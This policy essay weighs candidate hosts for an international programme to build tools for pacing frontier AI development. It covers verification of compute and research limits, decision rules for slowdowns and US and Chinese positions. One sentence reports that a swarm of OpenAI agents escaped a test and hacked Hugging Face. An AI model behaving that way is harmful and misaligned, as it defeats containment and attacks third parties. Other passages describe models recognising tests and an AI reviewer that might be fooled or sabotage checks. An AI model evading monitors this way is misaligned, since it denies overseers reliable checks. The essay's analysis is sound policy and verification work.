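# Who could host an international programme to develop tools for pacing AI: the United Nations, other existing bodies, or a new one

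## What was asked for in July 2026, and what was left open

Pacing AI means deliberately setting the speed at which companies and countries develop the most capable AI systems, which may include slowing it for a time. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers, the companies that train those systems, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They did not say who should run it. Work on that scale would need an organisation that can hire researchers, hold money and sign agreements with governments and companies. The request rules out none of the candidates, which are the United Nations, an existing arms-control body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, a small group of governments, and a new organisation.

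### The statement

The employees published their request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. It consists of two short paragraphs and a one-sentence request. Their argument starts from automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The leading companies believe they could be close to it. Nobody can predict how much it would speed up progress, but capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Industry, governments and the public may therefore need the option of taking more time to work on emerging risks, security and oversight. However, each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

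The signatories ask the US government to support "an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They want the effort to build on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models, but they don't say which work they mean.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that nobody is calling for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* also reads the request this way, as preparation for coordination that may come later. Some coverage blurred this distinction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the petition as urging Washington to back a framework "capable of throttling AI development". The distinction matters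 a great deal when choosing a host, because some governments might join a research organisation that works out how a slowdown could be done but would never join a body able to order one.

### Who signed, and what they disagree about

In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day of publication and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The statement's site later showed 1,386. On the first day, 533 signatories were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. thezvi quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on early signature counts and LinkedIn headcounts, that signatories made up 9.8% of the workforce at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

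The seniority of the signatories is more striking than their number. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines (Jakub Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao and John Schulman), along with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. thezvi found one conspicuous absence, Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The four employers with the most signatures are all American. The list is therefore good evidence that influential people in the US industry want an international effort, but it doesn't show what Chinese developers or any government would accept.

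Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped shape the wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, in posts on X that The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes in part and thezvi quotes in full. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors) pointed to the same need. OpenAI said AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world has to pace it, and that it hoped to help with work "led by the U.S. government" in which other laboratories and open-source developers would take part. The employees had asked Washington to support an international effort, not to lead one. The difference may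 just be loose drafting in a social-media post. But other governments, China most of all, would see a US-led programme very differently from a US-supported one, and if OpenAI meant what it wrote, it has already ruled out some possible hosts.

The signatories' personal comments show that signing commits them to very little. In akrolsmir's copy, Schulman values the statement mainly because it lets everyone see that others also think coordination may be necessary, and he would like the laboratories to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research is the right target for them, and he hopes the governance tools "will not be expansive or excessive". Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good. He signed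 anyway because, if someone does attempt it, he would rather they had planned it methodically than improvised it in a crisis. On the *Pacing the Frontier* site, Sutskever writes that the effort works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

They are no closer on who should take part. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the United States and China are all you would need to begin with, as thezvi reports. Several others speak to the point in akrolsmir's copy:

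- Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic says that it has to be global, because "We can't do this unless everyone does."
- Praneet Rathi, also of Anthropic, gives the elected US government a crucial role in administering coordination.
- Prakash Murugesan of Meta would leave decisions about safeguards to a consortium of scientists, engineers and government leaders accountable to the public.
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many proposals for a slowdown concentrate power, and wants mechanisms that don't let one actor own the future.

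Each of these views implies a different organisation. Ball's fits a bilateral arrangement, Reynolds-Haertle's needs near-universal membership, and Rathi's might need no new international body, only a US agency with foreign partners.

### What the wording leaves undecided

Compared with what governments would have to settle before they could set anything up, the request is thin.

- The signatories name no organisation to run the effort, and do not say whether an existing one would do.
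- "International" could mean two governments or nearly two hundred.
- There is no budget. "Support" might mean money, staff, diplomacy or just approval.
- The tools are "technical and governance" tools, with no examples of either.
- Nobody has the job of deciding when to use them, and there is no word on what evidence such a decision would need.

Some of this vagueness is surely deliberate. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) calls the language careful and slightly vague, and suggests that the unsettled state of US policy on AI may be the reason. thezvi admires the drafting because people can sign the text whatever they think about how large the risk is or whether action is needed soon. A more specific text would probably have lost signatures, but whoever designs the programme will have to answer the questions that the drafters avoided.

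The meaning of "pacing" is itself unsettled, as the blog Noahpinion soon noted. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability appear within a given jurisdiction, which may be a single country. The group suggests that starting with domestic regulation and expanding it abroad later may be the better order. In his September essay (below), Amodei uses the word more loosely, to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirm that they have. The first kind of pacing requires governments to have an agreed measure of capability and some way to see who is approaching the specified level, while Amodei's mainly requires skilled people inside the companies who can judge whether the safety work is any good. A programme could therefore spend years developing one set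 of tools while its members expected the other.

### Since July: Amodei's plan, and no recorded US answer

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says companies and governments need not take them strictly in order.

He begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer would give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's, to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. The idea is modelled on bank supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the companies are letting evaluators in without giving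 them the full access they promised, since even a company with nothing to hide has intellectual property to protect. If companies hesitate to give full access to evaluators they picked themselves, an international organisation with staff from rival countries should expect much less access.

Amodei's next step is for developers in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. In her comment on the July statement, Stephanie Chan of Google names antitrust rules as one obstacle. Amodei does not want to wait for legislation, though. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime.

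In the last step, which is global, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and would take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei's summary of the plan identifies the parties and the main obstacle, but mentions no organisation, treaty or decision procedure. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the same step as American coordination with China on AI safety, with US export controls staying in place. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile response, quotes a further condition from the September essay, that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" US companies hold over authoritarian regimes. These are terms on which the US might cooperate. A prospective host can learn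 from them which dispute it would be entering, but very little about how to set itself up.

The Business Times, Nolan and Axios report no official reply from the government to the employees' request, but all three wrote within days of its publication. Axios reports that Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, though this is one side's account of the conversation. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, says that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown in response to Amodei's essay. This doesn't settle the July request, because a president can refuse a slowdown and still fund the tools that would make one possible. Amodei also welcomes a new US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and points to a White House accord that favours evaluators inside companies, but neither is a programme to develop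 pacing tools. The government may have given a formal answer that none of these writers mentions, but on their evidence the request is still open.

### What a host is

From here on, "the programme" means the effort the employees asked for, a government-backed international project to develop pacing tools. Its host is the organisation that gives it a legal home, staff contracts, premises and accounts.

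A host can do this because it has legal personality, which means it can sign contracts, hold property and employ staff in its own name. A group of governments that only meets from time to time usually lacks legal personality, so if it wants an office, one of its members or another organisation has to sign the lease. The host's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its members have formally given it. Its secretariat is the permanent staff that does the work between members' meetings. A hosted programme is a halfway arrangement with its own board and budget, but it uses the legal status and administration of an existing organisation.

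The choice of host has practical consequences. Suppose a developer is willing to let the programme's researchers try out a measurement on an unreleased model. The company will want a confidentiality agreement, which a legal person has to sign. That signatory needs a mandate that covers work on AI models, and its secretariat has to employ the researchers, keep the results safe and answer for any leak. If the host's members include a government from which the company wants to keep the model secret, the company may well refuse to sign, however good the researchers are.

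### Developing, checking and deciding

People who discuss pacing tend to conflate three jobs: developing the tools, verifying that companies and countries comply, and deciding what the pace should be. For example, one tool might measure how much of a company's AI research its own AI systems now do. Researchers would develop it by designing the method and finding out how often it goes wrong. Verification would mean applying it in a company or country that may prefer a flattering result, in a way that the company or country cannot easily defeat. Deciding the pace would mean choosing what result should trigger a slowdown, who should slow down, and for how long.

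The July signatories asked only for the tools to be developed. In a comment that akrolsmir copied, Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, explicitly separates building the capacity from deciding when or whether to use it, which she thinks takes "great caution, rigorous evidence, and broad international consensus". Amodei's steps are mostly about checking, which his evaluators would do, and setting limits, which his coordinating democracies would do. Experts told Nolan that the companies want these jobs done too, by a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Such a party would need powers that nobody requested in July.

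The main argument for giving the jobs to separate bodies is that more governments may take part. A government risks little by paying for research into measurement, but a lot by joining a body that might one day tell its companies to stop. If it has to accept both, it may stay out altogether. Separation also partly addresses Achiam's fear of excessive governance. It will disappoint signatories such as Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, who wants binding oversight now and presumably sees a tool-building programme as a delay.

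The loudest complaint about the idea concerns the role of AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to pace. Shultz objects to the founder of a technology company making diplomatic recommendations on behalf of the United States. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, agrees with them at least that decisions about pace belong to democratic processes, not individual laboratories. These are strong arguments against companies deciding the pace, but much weaker ones against companies helping to build a measurement, although a company that helps to design a test also learns how to pass it.

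The separation can't be perfect. Whoever chooses what to measure shapes the later decision, because governments will argue about the numbers they have. Researchers also cannot show that a verification method works until they have tried it on a real developer with real secrets to protect. So while it is developing the tools, even a programme with no power to inspect will need developers to consent to some of the access an inspector would have.

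## What the programme would have to build, and what that requires of a host

How much of that access the programme needs depends on what it builds. Research on AI agreements points to four pieces of work: measuring how far AI systems have taken over AI research, verifying large-scale computing, verifying limits on research itself, and writing rules for when a slowdown starts and ends. Each needs different specialists and exposes different secrets, so a host that suits one may not suit another.

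### Measuring the automation of AI research

The simplest measure, the share of the work that AI systems do, is a poor guide to the speed of research. If AI writes nearly all of a company's code but every experiment still waits a week for available chips, the company's progress may hardly speed up. A government considering a slowdown would want to know how much faster the research is going, and why.

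Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes down a simple version of the relationship:

pace of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is a developer's total computing power, and x is the fraction that goes into making models more capable. F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 (it automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (it surpasses human scientists in every field). The term φ(F) is how productive research becomes with that model's help, and ε is how much difference extra computing makes. Gan sets ε at one half, so that four times the computing only doubles the pace, and assumes that φ rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1.

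Those values are assumptions that the programme would need to replace with measurements. The value of ε matters a great deal because it determines whether a shortage of chips would hold back automated research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how severe that bottleneck is, and that earlier work disagrees.

Most of the evidence is inside the companies. Scher reports that frontier developers are working to automate their engineers and researchers, that humans still matter in the process, and that the balance will probably shift substantially within several years. One of the sources for that forecast is a June 2026 post by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, so the forecast rests partly on a company's account of its own future. Outsiders can test finished models, and a high score shows that a model can do some piece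 of research. But a low score doesn't show that it can't, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and no current method can put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

Infrequent reports could also miss rapid progress. In Gan's full-speed scenario, which takes several of its numbers from the AI Futures Project, a developer gets from the bottom of the capability scale to the top in 18 months, spending about 15 months on the first half and about three on the second. With quarterly measurements, one report could show the developer at the middle of the scale and the next could show it at the top. The scenario is illustrative, but if real progress accelerates in a similar way, an annual report would be useless for pacing.

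For this work, a host needs access to company secrets above all: experiment records, computing budgets and models used internally but not released. It needs that access continually, under the same definitions for every company, and it needs staff who can tell when a company has classified its work in a flattering way. It also has to keep part of each test secret from the companies that helped to design it. The work hardly involves chip makers, and it hardly involves classified material unless governments run their own frontier projects.

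### Verifying large-scale computing

Training and running the most capable models takes thousands of specialised AI chips, which are easier to count than ideas. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out how states could check what such chips are being used for. It covers computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review.

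Verification starts with each party declaring its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. A verifier then checks the declarations. A party could cheat by misdescribing a computation, by openly running one that breaks the rules and hoping nobody notices, by running undeclared work on declared chips, or by hiding a whole cluster. A party that cheats will choose the method the verifier is least likely to catch, so being good at catching the other three is of little use. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four methods if fully developed.

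The most revealing layer is inside the chips. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software could sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model. A verifier would compare the certificates with the declarations. Chips that stop working without a current licence would also make a hidden cluster useless. A state could get round these measures by breaking the chip's security, disguising its code, or having a manufacturer build in a back door. Chip security has a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules. Developers still need a way to identify disguised models and data, a method for checking that a finished chip matches its published design, and more secure designs that the leading manufacturers will adopt. Existing chips may be impossible to fix, and replacing four million of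 Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid some of these difficulties because they are separate devices. They copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, which can expose a false description or a large undeclared job. An operator could defeat them by encrypting the traffic and withholding the key, or by keeping revealing exchanges where the tap can't copy them. The best taps would therefore need changes to proprietary hardware right next to the chips. Researchers also lack a method for proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job. For the analysis, they would need small computing clusters that both sides can guard, which they also lack.

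Analogue sensors, the third layer, record measurements such as power draw and temperature. If the chips use more power than the declared work needs, or the work seems unusually slow, they may be running something else as well. The verifier would also rerun random segments of the declared training to check whether the results roughly match. A cheat might fabricate a training record that passes this check, or keep the hidden work small enough to fall within the margin of error. This layer still lacks tests for fabricated records, good estimates of the power that a given job should use, and tamper-proof enclosures. A tight margin of error might require one sensor per chip, or millions in total.

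Taps and sensors can't detect a cluster they aren't connected to. For hidden clusters, both layers must rely instead on tracing chips from factory to scrapyard, or on servers that lock themselves when the owner breaks the rules.

The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes give employees a safe way to report to the verifier, and perhaps a reward. They can expose any of the four kinds of cheating and need little new technology, but a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal, closely watched staff. How well that would work depends on how few people the project needs. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, though automation would reduce such numbers.

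Interviews may catch people who never meant to disclose anything, because a false story is hard to keep consistent across a large staff. Well-rehearsed accomplices could still deceive the interviewers. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them, though Scher lists research into lie detection as an option. An international programme would have to decide whether to develop them, and some members would surely have uses for a good lie detector outside AI.

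The sixth layer, national intelligence, is the only one of the three that works without the other side's cooperation. Agencies could intercept communications, recruit sources or break into computers, while the target defends itself with ordinary counter-intelligence. Countries with weak services might rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. Baker and colleagues list no development challenges for any of the layers that rely on people, partly because their research was unclassified. An open international programme could not build intelligence tools of this kind, although it might work out how to use what agencies chose to share.

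Hiding a cluster looks likely to become the easiest of the four ways to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that, as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a violation, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner but has located the facilities that hold just 15%, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones.

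New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes tracking feasible, but they consider only the technical side, not the commercial and political question of whether these companies would open their production records. A programme with only the United States and China as members would leave out the Dutch and South Korean governments and have no formal channel to Taiwan.

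Very little money has gone to any of this. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of devices that monitor chips from outside. They also report a 2025 announcement of an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms, not all of it for verification. At $30,000 each, the upper total of $14.1 million would buy only 470 H100s. In early 2025, most of the challenges on their list were receiving little or no work. These figures are at least a year older than the July statement, and funding may have grown since. Even so, a host would need a far larger budget and the freedom to spend it on hardware as well as salaries.

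The programme would also need rival states to attack its tools. Baker and colleagues suggest developing and piloting the tools, then having world-class attackers try to break them, and only then manufacturing them. They mention intelligence agencies as possible attackers. Neither China nor the United States has reason to trust a sensor that only the other has tested. But an agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it for later use, and even an honest agency will not want to reveal its methods. The host therefore needs secure channels for classified findings, or at least a way for an agency to report that a device failed without saying how.

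The programme could start work without access to company secrets, by buying its own chips and testing taps and sensors on models whose code is already public. It would need a developer's data centre only for later pilots, when the devices would have been through hostile testing and the developer would have less reason to fear them.

### Verifying limits on research

All six layers are for large-scale computing, but a lot of AI research is small-scale. Scher cites an earlier finding that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A satellite's detection limit is more than a thousand times that amount. In a declared data centre with 10,000 chips, eight chips are 0.08% of the total, which is small enough to fall within a power sensor's margin of error.

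Governments might want to limit research anyway, because a cap on computing alone leaves developers free to get more out of the same chips. Scher asks how they could check such a limit, without settling which research it should cover. Several things would help them:

- Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project that wants to push the frontier eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to detect.
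- The people with the necessary skills probably number in the tens of thousands worldwide.
- If the research were a crime, most people and investors would leave it alone. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative.

Automating AI research would weaken all three. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any experts, so fewer people could blow the whistle or give themselves away in an interview. Models are also easy to copy, and a small one can run on consumer hardware. The one advantage for inspectors is that they can monitor AI systems far more intrusively than would be acceptable with people. The July signatories want the world to be able to pace automated research, but its arrival would weaken the verification methods that are closest to ready.

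Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering look best for finding secret projects. For developers that have declared themselves, the most promising approach is automated review, in which an AI system reads a company's code and experiment logs and tells inspectors only whether it has found forbidden work. Somebody would have to make sure that the reviewer sees all the code, that clever wording can't fool it, and that it isn't sabotaging the check.

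Inspectors could also review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory with a few chips can discover a better algorithm, but it would need a large cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters would be monitored. A state with a large hidden data centre would not need a monitored cluster, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

The programme would not have to build everything in the catalogue. Sting operations and international search warrants are police powers, and Scher warns that careless use of some mechanisms could lead to political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. A sensible first project would be the automated reviewer, tested on the code of developers who volunteer. This would require even more trust in the host than measuring automation does, because its staff would handle unpublished methods that competitors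 and foreign governments want and that may be short enough to memorise. They might also receive classified leads about suspected secret projects. Chip makers matter only if the limits extend to research on better chips, in which case their design tools and factories could also be checked.

Rival states would have to test the reviewer too, since each will suspect that the other has taught it to overlook something. Two countries could begin on their own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty co-written by Scher, calls for verification research to start early and allows systems piloted by two countries to grow into a multilateral framework.

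### Deciding when a slowdown starts and ends

An early design for decision rules came in 2023 from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models, and holds back related publications.
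3. The other developers get word of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause, the developer contains and studies the model and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches an agreed safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the pausing scheme, which differ mainly in who can decide to restart development. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself. Under a contract, the developers decide together. A common auditor could decide for all of them, or a regulator could do so by law. They think a common auditor is the best compromise between desirability and feasibility, with legal requirements to follow eventually. They leave open what the thresholds should be and how similar a model must be before its developer has to stop.

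Competition law is a serious obstacle to any version in which companies coordinate. Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement among rivals to stop developing a product could violate both, and US courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not competition lawyers, suggest that each developer make its commitment independently, that a third party pass on the warnings, and that everyone consult the authorities first. An international host could be that third party, but only the governments concerned could exempt anyone from American or European law.

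The scheme's trigger also doesn't suit the July signatories' purpose, because it is a dangerous capability in a particular model, while they are worried about the speed of AI development as a whole. Companies could also exploit the scheme. A developer that has fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and a leader might provoke one to hold back its competitors.

More recent proposals give governments a larger role. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has suggested that outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government cap it. The group's "Plan A" goes further, with the United States and China making an agreement in 2029, pausing at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restarting in 2040. Gan finds that rules for one country can backfire. In the model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe,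 but raises the total risk to the world if a foreign rival keeps racing. This supports writing the rules internationally from the beginning, although the result depends on assumptions about the rival that may be wrong.

How to end a slowdown has received much less thought. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets conditions for lapsing once its purpose has been met. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early. Finke proposes a five-year limit on the computing used in training. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to draft the conditions for relaxing the limit, and governments would then have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member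 could leave if extraordinary events required it, but would have to give four months' notice, because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

Five years may be too long to wait for the conditions. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the old frontier. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up when the pause begins but less than six after two years. The other side has less time to respond and must pay for closer monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, so the agreement is no longer in both countries' interest. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

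These dates deserve little weight because they rest on invented national payoffs, and Gan models a complete pause, whereas Finke has a ceiling on computing. The direction of change is more credible than the dates. If the agreement weakens over time, an organisation that starts drafting exit conditions on the first day of a slowdown may finish after the governments have given up. The programme should therefore draft them before a slowdown begins. The same reasoning gives the programme a financial case, since cheaper monitoring helps the agreement last longer.

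Writing decision rules requires negotiators, lawyers and analysts more than engineers, and costs little compared with hardware. The host mainly needs the rival governments to draft the rules together and rehearse them on invented cases, such as an ambiguous sensor reading or an AI system that fails one test and passes another. It also has to work quickly, since a year is too long to approve a change to its work plan if a member can leave on four months' notice.

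### The requirements compared

Six requirements recur across the four tools, in very different strengths. "Essential" means that the work would probably fail without it.

| What the host needs | Measuring automation | Verifying computing | Verifying research limits | Decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to company secrets | Essential: internal records and unreleased models | Low at first, high for pilots in real data centres | Essential: code, experiment logs and unpublished methods | Moderate: enough to know what a trigger would catch |
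| Protection of classified material | Low, unless governments run frontier projects | High: flaws that intelligence agencies find | High: leads on secret projects | Moderate: intelligence about suspected breaches |
| Cooperation of chip makers | Low | Essential: designs and production records | Low, unless limits cover chip research | Low |
| Testing by rival states | High: both sides must accept the numbers | Essential: both sides must try to break the devices | Essential: both sides must try to fool the reviewer | High: joint drafting and rehearsal |
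| Speed | Essential: frequent readings | Moderate: long development, but an early start | High: ready before automation removes human witnesses | Essential: exit conditions ready before a slowdown |
| Money | Moderate: expert staff and computing time | Highest: devices, test clusters and skilled attackers | Moderate: expert staff and secure premises | Lowest: mostly salaries and meetings |

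## What the United States, China and other governments have said they would accept

Even a host that met all of these requirements would be useless if the governments that control the companies and the chips refused to work with it, so their consent is the first test for any host. The United States and China matter far more than the rest, and US consent matters most. About 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15% is in China, according to UN scientific panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The American share may grow, since President Trump has said that he will not let US companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

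Consent can mean joining an organisation, paying for it, or just letting companies and officials cooperate with it. Washington might let its companies cooperate with an organisation it would never join. US and Chinese officials have mostly talked about AI governance in general, not about pacing tools, so anyone choosing a host has to infer much of what the two governments would accept.

### What Washington refuses

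In September 2025, the US representative told the UN Security Council that his country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also rejected global governance of AI outright at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said that forums such as the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", and argued that focusing on safety and speculative risks protects established companies from competition.

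In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, the Security Council held what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Kratsios's position had hardly changed. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and that he did not want a global regulator. Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) adds that he saw no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. He thought each country should regulate for its own people.

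Kratsios did accept international dialogue, so long as it did not "drift towards global governance". That condition should worry a prospective host. A programme to develop pacing tools might begin with no power over anyone, but a government that fears drift will worry that once the tools work, other members will want to use them, and the organisation that built them will already have the staff to do it.

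### What Washington allows

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, has been less discouraging. On 1 June 2026, he called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. The administration had not yet decided how far to take such cooperation.

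Helberg's examples are all harms that are already visible. The July signatories worry about something that has not fully happened yet, so their case is harder to fit under his heading, although agents that break into other people's computers surely count as a cybersecurity threat. He also seems to have had friendly countries in mind. Nextgov notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" and criticises Chinese companies' influence on standards.

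At home, the administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the day after Helberg spoke. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order creates a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The only stated purpose of this access is to identify covered models. The order does not directly mention testing, and it expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing or clearance.

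A programme that relied on developers' consent and could not block a release would therefore require no more of companies legally than Washington already does, but it would require much more in practice. The order gives access to the US government, not to foreign researchers. A 30-day window before release is also too late for measuring automated research, because a company may already have been using the model internally for months.

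### The talks with China

The clearest sign that Washington will work with a rival on AI came in September. At a meeting with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The proposal did not include chip export controls. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to the system at their Washington summit that week. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, according to a White House fact sheet described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

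The two governments' accounts differed slightly even on what to call AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, but continued to say "AI". A more important problem is that the September announcements did not define "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the hotline.

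On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most encouraging remark for the programme in the US record, because the two governments would be discussing how to measure AI systems. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the remark came with no commitment to slow development.

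Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group. Their meeting produced one specific understanding and some warm words:

- Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
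- Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ could find no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.
- Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He himself would oppose any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Frudd (2026) quotes the interview in *Bessent*.
- Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

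Neither KJZZ nor The Straits Times reports any result on testing models or defining an incident, the two subjects closest to the programme's work.

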